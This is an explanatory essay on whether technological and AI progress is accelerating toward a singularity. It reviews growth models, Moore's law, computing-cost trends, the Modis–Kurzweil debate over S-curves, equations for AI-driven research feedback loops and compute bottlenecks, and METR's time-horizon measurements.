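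David Roodman, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, returned to a single law of growth but added chance. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), the growth rate tends to rise with the size of the economy, and random shocks push the rate up or down. A plague or a lucky century therefore changes the economy's later path, whereas von Foerster had treated each deviation as scatter around a fixed curve. Fitted to economic output from 10,000 BC to 2019, the model reached infinite output in a median year of 2047, with individual simulations spread over several decades.

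Roodman took the infinity as a sign that the model left something out, such as natural resources, rather than as a literal forecast. He also thought it showed that an economy with this kind of feedback is unstable and could collapse as well as explode. Compared with the model's predictions, growth was surprisingly fast in the nineteenth century and surprisingly slow in the last few decades. One would expect such a slowdown if the link between output and population had broken.

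Nordhaus's tests, four of which counted against an approaching singularity, avoid much of this difficulty because they look for other changes that should occur if cheap computing were replacing labour, rather than extending a curve. Productivity and wages should have been rising faster and faster, but they were not. Capital's share of income should have been growing, and so should the share of capital made up of computers and software. Both were growing, but too slowly to bring a singularity within decades. Tests like these can detect that part of the process behind a trend has failed while the trend itself still seems to hold. A similar check on birth rates would have warned von Foerster's readers well before 1993.

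### Turning money into researchers

In an essay that the SSC Podcast (2019) released as an episode, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander drew a more hopeful conclusion for believers in the singularity, though he begins with bad news for them. The doubling time of the world economy shrank for thousands of years, then stopped shrinking around 1960, about when population growth stopped accelerating. Alexander thinks the change in population growth caused the change in economic growth, because economic growth needs new ideas and the number of people to have them was no longer growing fast enough.

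More wealth had once led to more food, more food to more people, and more people to more ideas. Once families became smaller, there was no reliable way to turn wealth into more researchers. Industry could not make up the difference, because machines such as tractors replaced farmhands but did not invent better machines. A rich society can send a larger share of its people to university, but that share soon reaches a limit.

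AI might provide a feedback loop. If computers can do research, they could produce ideas that raise output, and the extra output would pay for more computers. The systems would not have to be much cleverer than people, because growth in Kremer's model depends on the number of minds. The length of a human generation, about twenty years, would have stopped von Foerster's curve in any case, but copying a program takes far less time. Solomonoff's 1985 equations contain much the same loop, with a research budget in place of the whole economy.

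Alexander labelled the essay very speculative and expected some other bottleneck to appear eventually. His argument explains why the failure of the 1960 forecast does not refute forecasts about AI, because the link that broke was biological and AI would replace it. But the argument also relies on Kremer's assumption that each person improves technology by the same percentage however advanced it already is. If ideas get harder to find, the number of researchers has to grow just to keep progress steady.

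Someone also has to keep reinvesting the gains. In the twentieth century, parents who could afford more children spent the money on other things. The owners of AI systems would have to keep spending their gains on more computers.

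## Have the doubling times of technologies been shrinking, or do they end in a ceiling?

The doubling time of world population shrank until the 1960s and has lengthened since. The best-known doubling time in technology, that of the number of components on a chip, has only grown longer. In 1965 Gordon Moore noticed that this number was doubling every year and projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. The forecast came true, but Moore (1975) then predicted that doubling would slow to every two years by the end of the decade. Some of the earlier growth had come from clever circuit design, which he thought could contribute only one more factor of four.

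The new pace lasted for about four decades. Then Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, said that a doubling was taking closer to two and a half years (Fortune, 2015). A later chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, said in a talk that it was "closer to every three years now" (EMSNow, *Intel's CEO says Moore's Law is slowing to a three-year cadence*). The doubling time has therefore roughly tripled since 1965, even though far more researchers now work on chips.

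Density, the number of transistors in a given area, is growing more slowly still. A senior vice president of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, says in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC SVP Kevin Zhang opens up on process technology development* that each new generation of its manufacturing process now increases density by about 20 per cent. At that rate density takes nearly four generations to double, or roughly eight to eleven years if a generation lasts two to three years. Manufacturers partly make up for this by joining several pieces of silicon in one package.

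The price of a transistor has also stopped falling, according to Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, which estimates that the cost was almost flat for several generations and is now rising in the newest ones. Wong, Koch and Chiang (2026), in *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials*, write that improvements in density, power consumption and chip cost have "slowed to a crawl" during the industry's biggest boom yet.

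### Computing power per dollar

Kurzweil bases his case on how many calculations per second a dollar buys rather than on Moore's law, which he expected in 2001 to end by 2019. He prefers this measure because it includes every kind of improvement and goes back to before the first chip. When he plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century on a logarithmic scale, the points curved upward rather than forming the straight line that exponential growth makes. Computing speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and by 2001 it was doubling every year.

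Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested this kind of claim more carefully. They used six historical series on data storage, data transmission and computing speed, with and without an adjustment for cost. Five of the six begin in the nineteenth century. To each series they fitted a curve that one can write as

y = (C/(t* − t))^p.

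The curve is an ordinary hyperbola if p is 1, and almost exponential if p is very large and t* is very distant. Between these cases, the doubling time falls by the same amount every year and reaches zero at t*. In all six series, the best-fitting curve had a shrinking doubling time, and the difference from an exponential was statistically significant.

This is the best evidence for accelerating change in any single field of technology, but it does not show that a singularity is coming. The margins of error on t* were too wide for a meaningful date. Kurzweil's double exponential, which never reaches infinity, fitted about as well. So did two ordinary exponentials joined at a single break, which scored slightly better than the hyperbola in five of the six series. Nagy and colleagues could not choose between these curves, which almost coincide over the period with data and then diverge widely.

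The version with a single break supports Kurzweil's argument least, because one jump to a faster pace would shorten the average doubling time but give no reason to expect another. Nordhaus, studying the history of computing, had also found one major break, around the Second World War, when electronics began to replace mechanical calculation.

The acceleration was also uneven. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, whose analysis appears in AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing*, found that growth in computing per dollar slowed in the 1970s and 1980s, then sped up to a tenfold increase every three and a half years, or a doubling about once a year. That rate matches Kurzweil's figure for 2001, but it looks more like a peak in a fluctuating rate than the next step in a series of shrinking doubling times.

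Nagy and colleagues took their series from a compilation published in 2006, so the data don't include the last twenty years. More recent estimates cover graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the computing for AI. They come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, and from *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* by Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026).

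| Period | Machines | Years for computing per dollar to double | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910–1950 | calculators and early computers | 3 | Kurzweil |
| 1950–1966 | computers | 2 | Kurzweil |
| around 2001 | computers | 1 | Kurzweil |
| 2006–2021 | GPUs of all kinds | 2.5 | Epoch AI |
| 2007–2025 | Nvidia data-centre GPUs | 2.0 (16-bit) or 2.5 (32-bit) | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| 2023–2025 | AI chips sold | 1.7 | Epoch AI |

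The machines differ too much for exact comparison, but none of the later figures continues Kurzweil's sequence of three, two and one years. Between 2001 and 2025, a doubling every year would have made computing about 17 million times cheaper, and a doubling every two years about 4,000 times cheaper. In a reply printed with Modis's 2012 chapter, Kurzweil still maintained that the trend was "speeding up, not slowing down", citing a chart that ended in 2008. According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, published in the personal newsletter Letters from Prometheus, computing per $1,000 in 2023 was about a hundredth of what Kurzweil had projected, even by his own data.

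The latest figure in the table, 1.7 years, could be the start of a new acceleration, but three years of data are too few to tell. Epoch AI gives a range of 1.4 to 2.3 years, and growth was uneven. Performance per dollar rose by only 6 per cent a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's new Blackwell chips.

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have outpaced Moore's law partly because engineers redesigned them for AI. In 2016 and 2017 Nvidia added hardware for 16-bit numbers, which need half as much memory as 32-bit ones, and Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply small grids of numbers at once. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, these changes raised 16-bit performance roughly tenfold. Memory capacity per dollar has grown much more slowly, doubling about every eight years at the growth rates they report. The top chips' performance on 64-bit numbers,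 which many scientific calculations need, has fallen since 2022.

The gains from using shorter numbers also run out. The newest chips can calculate with four-bit numbers, and engineers can halve that length only twice more before they reach a single bit.

### Airliners and S-curves

Some technologies almost entirely stop improving on the measure that once defined their progress. The Douglas DC-3 of 1936 cruised at about 200 miles an hour and the Boeing 707 of 1958 at nearly 600, a rate of one doubling about every fourteen years. If that rate had continued, airliners would now fly at well over 10,000 miles an hour. The Boeing 787, which entered service in 2011, flies at about the same speed as the 707.

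Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, so physics did not set this limit. But air resistance rises steeply near the speed of sound, so Concorde burned far more fuel per passenger than slower airliners, and its sonic boom kept it from flying at full speed over most land. Few people would pay that much to arrive earlier. Modis expects demand to limit computing in the same way, long before physics does. He points out that drivers no longer ask for ever faster cars and that nobody wants a thinner pocket calculator.

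Growth that starts out exponential, then slows and levels off, follows an S-curve. The simplest example is the logistic curve, on which growth depends both on the level X reached so far and on how much room is left below a ceiling M:

dX/dt = αX(1 − X/M).

Here α is the early growth rate. The solution is

X = M/(1 + e^(−α(t − t₀))),

where t₀ is the date at which X reaches half the ceiling and grows fastest. Near the start, X/M is close to zero, so the equation becomes dX/dt = αX, which is exponential growth.

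Someone who mistakes the early part of this curve for an exponential will predict values that are too high, but only slightly at first. When X has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the exponential is too high by p/(1 − p) times the actual value of X.

| Share of the ceiling reached | Error of the exponential | Ceiling, relative to the present level |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 100 times |
| 10% | 11% | 10 times |
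| 13% | 15% | 7.7 times |
| 25% | 33% | 4 times |
| 50% | 100% | 2 times |

Modis thinks most people would notice a difference of 15 per cent. By that standard, the two curves look alike until growth has reached about 13 per cent of its ceiling, when roughly a sevenfold increase remains.

### The knee of the curve

An exponential curve has no "knee", although Kurzweil thought many technologies were close to theirs. Every part of the curve has the same shape, because multiplying 2^t by 2^h gives 2^(t + h), which is the original curve moved h units to the left. The growth of Kurzweil's lily pads, for instance, seems to bend upward in the last week before they cover the lake. On a graph only tall enough to show a tenth of the lake, the same bend appears ten days earlier.

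Modis therefore redefined the "knee" as the moment when a trend that still looks exponential begins to have serious effects on society. The trend must then be below about 13 per cent of its ceiling, or it would no longer look exponential. He also argued that it cannot be far below 10 per cent, because a process that has barely begun cannot matter much and, like a tree seedling at less than a tenth of its final height, is still easily destroyed.

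He tried this on three cases. Cars had replaced almost all horses in American personal transport by the early 1930s, when the country's cumulative oil production had reached about 7 per cent of the ceiling he calculated. He put the knee for world population at 8 per cent of its ceiling, and for Moore's law at about 12.5 per cent. After a knee, there could therefore be at most about a fourteenfold increase, which he considered too little for a singularity.

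The table supports only the lower limit in this argument. A trend that still looks exponential has at least a sevenfold increase ahead, but the increase could be a millionfold. The upper limit depends on the seedling analogy, and computers are a clear counterexample. They had already changed banking, science and warfare by the 1970s, when a microprocessor had a few thousand transistors. Chips now have tens of billions, so computing mattered to society at far less than a thousandth of its eventual level.

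### One S-curve after another

In his reply to Modis, Kurzweil agreed that every individual method follows an S-curve, and complained that his own book had already said so. But he argued again that paradigm shifts keep the overall growth going. In the 1950s engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could shrink them no further and had to move on to transistors, and he expected three-dimensional circuits to replace flat chips. On this view, the smooth exponential in computing power per dollar is made up of many S-curves, each starting before the last has levelled off.

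Better software can extend the series too. Kurzweil cites an example from Martin Grötschel, an expert in optimisation, about a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Processors had become about 1,000 times faster and algorithms about 43,000 times faster. The combined speedup amounts to one doubling every seven months, although a single problem is weak evidence about software in general.

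In his chapter, Modis had already answered the point about successive methods. He argued that a series of S-curves can itself follow a larger S-curve, called an envelope, which also levels off. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four bursts over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves. In each case, the waves added up to a larger S-curve. Kurzweil dismissed this as irrelevant, but he too accepts that computing will eventually reach a limit. They disagree about how far away that limit is, and the examples do not settle the question. Discovery of the stable elements had to end because their number is finite, but nobody knows how many ways there are to build a computer.

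Modis also concluded, contrary to the usual argument about shrinking intervals, that a technology may be nearing its ceiling when new products arrive faster and faster. In his model of the envelope, the separate S-curves last longest in the middle and become shorter towards both ends. If product lifetimes have shrunk to 30 per cent of the longest, he estimates that the technology is 87 per cent exhausted.

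He applied this to Microsoft Windows. Windows XP had gone the longest before a successor appeared, and the next two versions each lasted little more than half as long. He concluded that Windows was between 69 and 80 per cent exhausted and would stop growing by the late 2020s. But Microsoft kept updating Windows 10, released in 2015, and did not replace it for six years, longer than XP had lasted. The gap between versions depended on how the company chose to sell its software, so it was a poor measure of whether technological progress was speeding up or slowing down.

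### How the critic's forecasts turned out

One of Modis's S-curves gave a very accurate forecast. He fitted it to data up to 1988 on AIDS's share of deaths in the United States, and predicted that the share would level off at 2.3 per cent in the 1990s. Some forecasters in the late 1980s expected it to keep rising. The share levelled off as Modis predicted, and later declined as better drugs became available.

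His internet forecast did badly. In 2005 and again in 2012, he wrote that the rush to get online was over for the time being. He thought use had reached its ceiling of 72 per cent in the United States and would not rise much above 67 per cent in the European Union. He expected use in the rest of the world to grow from 18 per cent to a ceiling of 33 per cent within ten years.

The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that collects these figures, counted about six billion internet users in 2025, nearly three quarters of humanity. More than 90 per cent of people in the United States and the European Union now use the internet, but even if everyone there did, about 70 per cent of people elsewhere would have to be online to reach that total. That is more than twice the ceiling Modis gave. He had added that a new wave of growth would eventually begin in Africa, China and India,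 after about a decade of slow growth. The wave came without that pause, and the number of users worldwide had already doubled between 2005 and 2010.

He also thought that the output of the American economy was nearing the midpoint of an S-curve, and that growth would slow progressively from 2013. Past the midpoint of such a curve, the economy adds less output each year than the year before. Growth had already slowed since the decades after the Second World War, which is why an S-curve fitted the older data better than an exponential. But according to official US figures, output after inflation grew by about a third between 2012 and 2024, or about 2.5 per cent a year. The average rate was almost the same in the first six years as in the last six, despite the pandemic, so the amount added each year rose, whereas his curve required it to fall.

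Modis predicted that Moore's law would increase the number of transistors on a chip at most eightfold after 2012. Nvidia's largest graphics chip had about 7 billion transistors that year, and its H100, released ten years later, exceeds that limit with 80 billion on a single piece of silicon. His curve for cumulative American oil production implied that annual output would dwindle, but hydraulic fracturing of shale has since raised it well above its previous peak, in 1970. Fracturing is the kind of replacement technology Kurzweil described, although he considers the oil industry irrelevant to his theory.

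### A ceiling of unknown height

Computing has a physical ceiling. The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out in 1961 that erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, and the energy in a system limits how quickly it can change from one state to another. In his reply to Modis, Kurzweil estimated from such limits that computing per dollar could still improve by a factor of trillions. A factor of one trillion is about forty doublings, which would take eighty years at one doubling every two years. The money to keep improving chips could run out long before then. Nagy and colleagues cite a 2004 estimate that the cost of building a chip factory doubles every three years.

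Growth so far gives almost no indication of how high the ceiling is. If the ceiling is 100 times the present level, an exponential is already wrong by 1 per cent, and if it is 10,000 times the present level, by 0.01 per cent. Few historical records are accurate enough to distinguish the two cases. Modis himself obtained two very different ceilings for world population. His S-curve fitted to data since 1900 flattens during this century, while the one fitted to data since the time of Christ levels off around the year 2700 at 1.75 trillion people, with an uncertainty of up to 75 per cent.

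The date when Moore's law would end has proved almost as hard to predict. In 1995 Moore expected five more generations of chips, and he later put the end of his law at about 2015, while Kurzweil expected it to last until 2019. TSMC has published plans for new processes up to 2029, although one has been delayed to 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029*. So far, the end that Moore and Kurzweil expected has come as a lengthening of the doubling time.

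In his reply, published with Modis's chapter, Vinge says the critical question is how much computing power and what software superhuman intelligence requires, and whether progress will reach that level. Any ceiling rules out infinite growth at a finite date, but machines could still surpass people if the ceiling is high enough.

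## Could AI research shorten its own doubling times?

For most of the history of computing, people did all the research, and chipmakers had to keep adding researchers to sustain the doublings. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which better AI systems enlarge the workforce that builds their successors. This loop closely resembles the one in Solomonoff's 1985 equations.

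Recent models of the loop in which AI speeds up AI research mostly concern software. A better training method can run on chips a company already owns, while a new chip factory takes years to build. Part of the loop already exists. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coding systems had grown a hundredfold in six months. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) count this as evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but calculate that the loop is not yet strong enough to keep accelerating by itself.

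### A model of the loop

Let A be the efficiency of AI software. If training a system to a given level of ability took 100 units of computing power last year and takes 50 now, A has doubled. Most of the models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technology in general:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β).

L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The other two constants determine whether growth speeds up or slows down.

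- λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ. If λ is 1, progress is twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, it is only about 1.5 times as fast, because people repeat one another's work and spend time coordinating.
- β (beta) allows for ideas getting harder to find. If the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of A divides the percentage growth rate by 2^β.

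With any β above zero, a fixed number of human researchers makes slower and slower progress. But suppose that AI systems do all the research, on an amount of computing power C. When their efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many of them, so L = CA. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β).

If C stays constant, this is a power law, and growth accelerates when the exponent is above 1, which happens when λ is greater than β. The ratio r = λ/β is called the returns to research, so the threshold is r = 1. The table uses λ = 0.6 and two values of β, and the first doubling is assumed to take a year.

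| | β = 0.4 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent of A | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Returns to research, r | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Successive doublings, in years | 1, 0.87, 0.76, 0.66, … | 1, 1.15, 1.32, 1.52, … |
| Time for ten doublings | 5.8 years | 20 years |
| Time for infinitely many | 7.7 years | no limit |

In both columns, each doubling of A doubles the workforce, which speeds up research by a factor of 1.52. In the first column, ideas get harder to find by a factor of only 1.32, so each doubling takes less time than the last. In the second, they get harder to find by a factor of 1.74, so each doubling takes longer.

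The model accounts for the number of researchers but not their ability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that, on this reasoning, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. It therefore separates efficiency from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Making a system cheaper to run does little for the tasks it cannot do. Ord also notes that the equation describes an explosion of labour rather than intelligence, but he treats the model as something of a lower bound on how fast progress could be, because AI systems doing research could work on becoming cleverer as well as cheaper.

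### Moore's law and its researchers

The best-known evidence on returns to research comes from computer chips. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that sustaining Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, took about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

The philosopher David Thorstad uses this result in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a paper Riley Harris summarised on the Effective Altruism Forum. Nick Bostrom had argued that a roughly constant design effort doubles computing capacity every 18 months, so a more intelligent designer would shorten the doublings. Thorstad replies that the effort was never constant, a point Kitchen had made to Yudkowsky in 1996. The easiest discoveries come first, so AI researchers would face the harder ones that remain.

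However, falling productivity does not put chips on the slow side of the threshold. An eighteenfold increase in effort is a little over four doublings. If transistor counts doubled every two years, they doubled about 21 times in the same period, or about five times for each doubling of effort. That makes r about 5. If the chips themselves had been doing the research, the workforce would have grown about three-million-fold instead of eighteenfold, far more than enough to offset the harder ideas. (The return must be lower now, since the doubling time has lengthened while the number of researchers has kept growing.)

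Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu generalise the argument in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). Standard growth models in which ideas get harder to find still predict superexponential growth if output can buy more labour, as it could if AI did the work. One reader cited their paper against Thorstad in the comments on Harris's summary. Another replied that Thorstad had never called diminishing returns decisive, only one of several reasons to demand a strong argument for the singularity. That reply is fair, but the equation already includes diminishing returns as β, so the question still has to be settled by measurement.

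Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. The number of transistors on the largest chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but nobody thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. This objection depends partly on the units used to measure performance, such as chess ratings. It also matters less once a system can do research, because the standard model then requires only that researchers become cheaper, not that their intelligence grow in proportion to the hardware.

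### Returns to research in AI software

For software, r is easier to estimate than λ and β separately. If efficiency and research inputs both grow at steady percentage rates, the extra inputs must be just offsetting the greater difficulty of finding new ideas, and r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of inputs. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) used this ratio in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* Their best guess for r was slightly above 1, with a wide range on both sides.

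Cunningham and colleagues collected more recent estimates of both growth rates. The staff of leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. The table shows the r that each estimate of efficiency growth would imply if research inputs tripled every year.

| What researchers measured | Growth in efficiency per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
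| Pretraining, small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Pretraining, the largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, an earlier estimate | 3 times | 1.0 |
| All stages of training | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| All stages of training, a 2026 estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The estimates fall on both sides of 1, largely because of differences in what counts as efficiency. A study of software in general by Erdil and colleagues was also inconclusive. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls its evidence inconclusive, but considers hyperbolic growth plausible enough to prepare for.

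The first two rows also show a weakness in the standard model. Efficiency has improved faster for large models than for small ones, so some new methods evidently help only at scale. If computing power stopped growing, those gains would shrink. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version in which AI researchers could invent ever better algorithms, but their systems would not become more capable until someone built more computers.

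Past returns may not last, either. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His example was Alan Turing, who was only somewhat better at design than an average person but designed the computer. Thorstad answers that such a case shows at most that the relation holds at one level of intelligence, while a singularity requires it at every level. Estimates of r are similarly limited, because researchers have measured it over only a few years of AI progress.

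### How strong is the loop now?

The standard model assumes AI does all the research. While people still do much of it, doubling efficiency may fall far short of doubling research effort. Cunningham and colleagues therefore asked how much each improvement in AI adds to that effort in practice.

The measure of ability here is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. At past rates, each doubling of efficiency raises the score by about 4.5 points. If r is 1, the loop sustains an acceleration only if those 4.5 points at least double research effort, or add about 15 per cent per point.

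One estimate of the actual figure compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 along with Anthropic's first coding agent, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early studies found no clear gain in engineers' productivity from AI. By 2026, engineers surveyed by Anthropic reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. At that rate, each doubling of efficiency multiplies research effort by about 1.5.

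This puts the loop below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is probably too high. A twofold gain, the top of the range in a METR survey, would mean only about 4 per cent a point. But the threshold is also uncertain. If efficiency grows tenfold a year while inputs triple, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent. AI's contribution is rising as well, so the loop could cross the threshold later even if it has not yet.

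Software is also only one of the feedback loops. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each of three loops could sustain an acceleration without the others: about 50 per cent for better software, 65 per cent for better chip designs and manufacturing methods, and 80 per cent for making more chips. These figures are judgements rather than measurements, and the loops with better odds are slower.

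*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines several feedback loops in one model. Research in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and only 5 per cent of research in other fields leads to a singularity within six years. This result shows that weak feedback loops can combine into a strong one. The six-year figure is less informative because it assumes that the trends continue far beyond the observed range.

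In a METR survey in August 2025, forecasters estimated the chance that the growth rate of effective computing power, which combines hardware with software efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median expert put it at 20 per cent, and the median superforecaster, someone with a strong forecasting record, put it at 8 per cent.

### Experiments need computers

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes computing power. In 2024, about 90 per cent of OpenAI's computing power for research and development went to experiments and other work besides final training runs. A million automated researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

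In the simplest version of this objection, the loop multiplies only part of the research input. Suppose labour accounts for a third of research input and experiments for the rest, in the sense that doubling labour alone raises the total by a factor of 2^(1/3). With computing power fixed, the returns to automated labour are a third of r, so an r of 1.5 becomes 0.5. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill report estimates for computer vision, language models and other kinds of AI that leave a substantial chance that r is above 1. But allowing for limited computing power cuts the returns to about a third, which is below 1. They consider the data weak and recommend targeted experiments.

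Scarce computing power might also set an absolute limit, however many researchers there are. Economists often model inputs that cannot fully replace each other with a formula such as

speed of progress = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where L is research labour, E is computing power for experiments, and both start at 1. If ρ (rho) is negative, each input holds back the other. With ρ at −0.2 and unlimited labour, the first term disappears and the speed approaches 2⁵, or 32 times the starting speed. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives a ceiling of about 30 for this value of ρ.

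The ceiling is about 1,000 if ρ is −0.1 but only 4 if ρ is −0.5. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well labour can replace computing power, but their results were inconclusive. Computing power per researcher has changed by several orders of magnitude without a shortage of either input halting progress, which is some reason to doubt that ρ is strongly negative. Better algorithms also mean that small experiments need less computing power, so the same chips can run more of them. That would help less if important ideas can be tested only on models close to the largest size, because those models keep growing.

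AI may also speed up only some of the work. If a system uses half its computing power on each of two processes, and AI researchers know how to improve only one, the whole system would become only twice as efficient even if that process no longer needed any computing power. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, especially in tasks where a computer can check the answer with little computation. Software efficiency could accelerate for a while even if AI improved much more slowly at most other work.

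### Too many researchers at once

The standard model assumes that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same factor, whether from ten to twenty or from a billion to two billion. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this cannot be right. Today's engineers could not double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, however many of them worked on it. They would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over, and some of these steps cannot begin until others have finished.

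Each step of an AI training run depends on the one before, so extra chips allow more runs at once but do not necessarily make one run finish sooner. Researchers also have to divide up the work, avoid repeating it and combine the results. Trammell calls the means of doing this "parallelization technology". Software that coordinates a team of AI agents is one example.

The outcome then depends on how fast this technology improves. If it keeps up with the growing workforce, the standard result still holds. If it falls behind the workforce but still improves faster than the technology under study, an explosion still occurs, but more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but will not keep raising it. Nobody has good measurements of how fast the technology improves. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI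 agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time, to find the point where adding agents stops helping.

Automated researchers also have advantages that the model leaves out. They can share code and experimental records without years of training, and each of them can become more intelligent. At present, though, their ideas are too similar because they are copies of one another. Trammell says a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. He expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

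### The shortest possible trip round the loop

Ord's objection to an approaching singularity is more general: the generation time would have to fall toward zero, which he thinks very unlikely.

Generation times differ widely. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades, while developing a better pretraining method takes months. An AI system can rewrite its own scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions, in seconds. But the scaffold is only a small part of the system, so the gains from rewriting it would probably run out quickly unless the underlying model also improved. Automation might greatly shorten the slower processes, but each includes steps that need some minimum time.

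If each round of AI improvement multiplies ability by the same factor, and rounds have a minimum length, growth happens in phases. At first, people do the research and growth is exponential at the human pace. As AI takes over the research, the rounds get shorter and the growth rate rises, so growth is superexponential. Once the rounds reach their minimum length, growth is exponential again, at a much faster rate. Finally, growth levels off as AI approaches some ceiling, which could come from the available hardware, a shortage of training data or the limits of neural networks.

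For example, suppose that efficiency doubles with every trip, that the first trip takes a year, and that each later trip is 10 per cent shorter. Without a minimum, infinitely many trips would fit into ten years, producing a singularity. If no trip can take less than a month, the trips reach that minimum after a little over nine years, and efficiency then doubles once a month. No singularity occurs, but by the end of year ten efficiency has doubled 33 times, an increase of more than eight billion times. At the original pace it would have doubled ten times, an increase of about a thousand times. A ceiling on efficiency might stop the process earlier, but the minimum generation time by itself does little to limit the total growth.

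The models therefore support the possibility of a period of acceleration, but not a confident forecast of one. The limits that rule out a singularity still leave room for very large changes. Even if the computing bottleneck capped the speedup at 30 times, a single year could bring up to thirty years of software progress at the starting pace. Ord points out that AI research could become dangerously fast even if it never accelerated after people handed it over to AI. If automation made it ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

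## Do measurements of AI show shortening doubling times?

On most measures that go back far enough, AI has improved faster since 2024 than it did before. It is harder to tell whether doubling times are still shrinking or fell once and then levelled off. Only continued shrinking would lead towards a singularity. Most of the argument concerns a single series, METR's time horizon.

### How METR measures a time horizon

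METR tests AI systems on more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all of which a computer can score. It measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. For most tasks, METR pays contractors to do the work as fast as they can and averages the times of those who succeed. The contractors have about five years of experience but don't know the project, so a "two-hour task" is one that would take a new employee two hours.

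Each AI system attempts every task six times. Its success rate is lower on tasks that take people longer, and METR fits a falling S-curve to the results. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses a 50 per cent success rate. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, it was 2 hours and 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

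The horizon measures how long tasks take a person, not the AI, which usually finishes several times faster. METR also reports a much shorter 80 per cent horizon, which was 25 minutes for GPT-5.

### From seven months to under four

When METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019, or growing about 3.3 times a year. METR noted that the doubling time since 2024 might be only three to five months, but *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that this estimate rested on six data points.

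Later estimates of the doubling time were also shorter. The figures for single years are from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025).

| Models covered | Version of the test | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | original | about 7 months |
| 2024 | original | 185 days |
| 2025, up to August | original | 135 days |
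| since 2023 | original | 165 days |
| since 2023 | 1.1 (January 2026) | 131 days |
| latest report, November 2026 | new, with longer tasks | about 3.6 months (110 days) |

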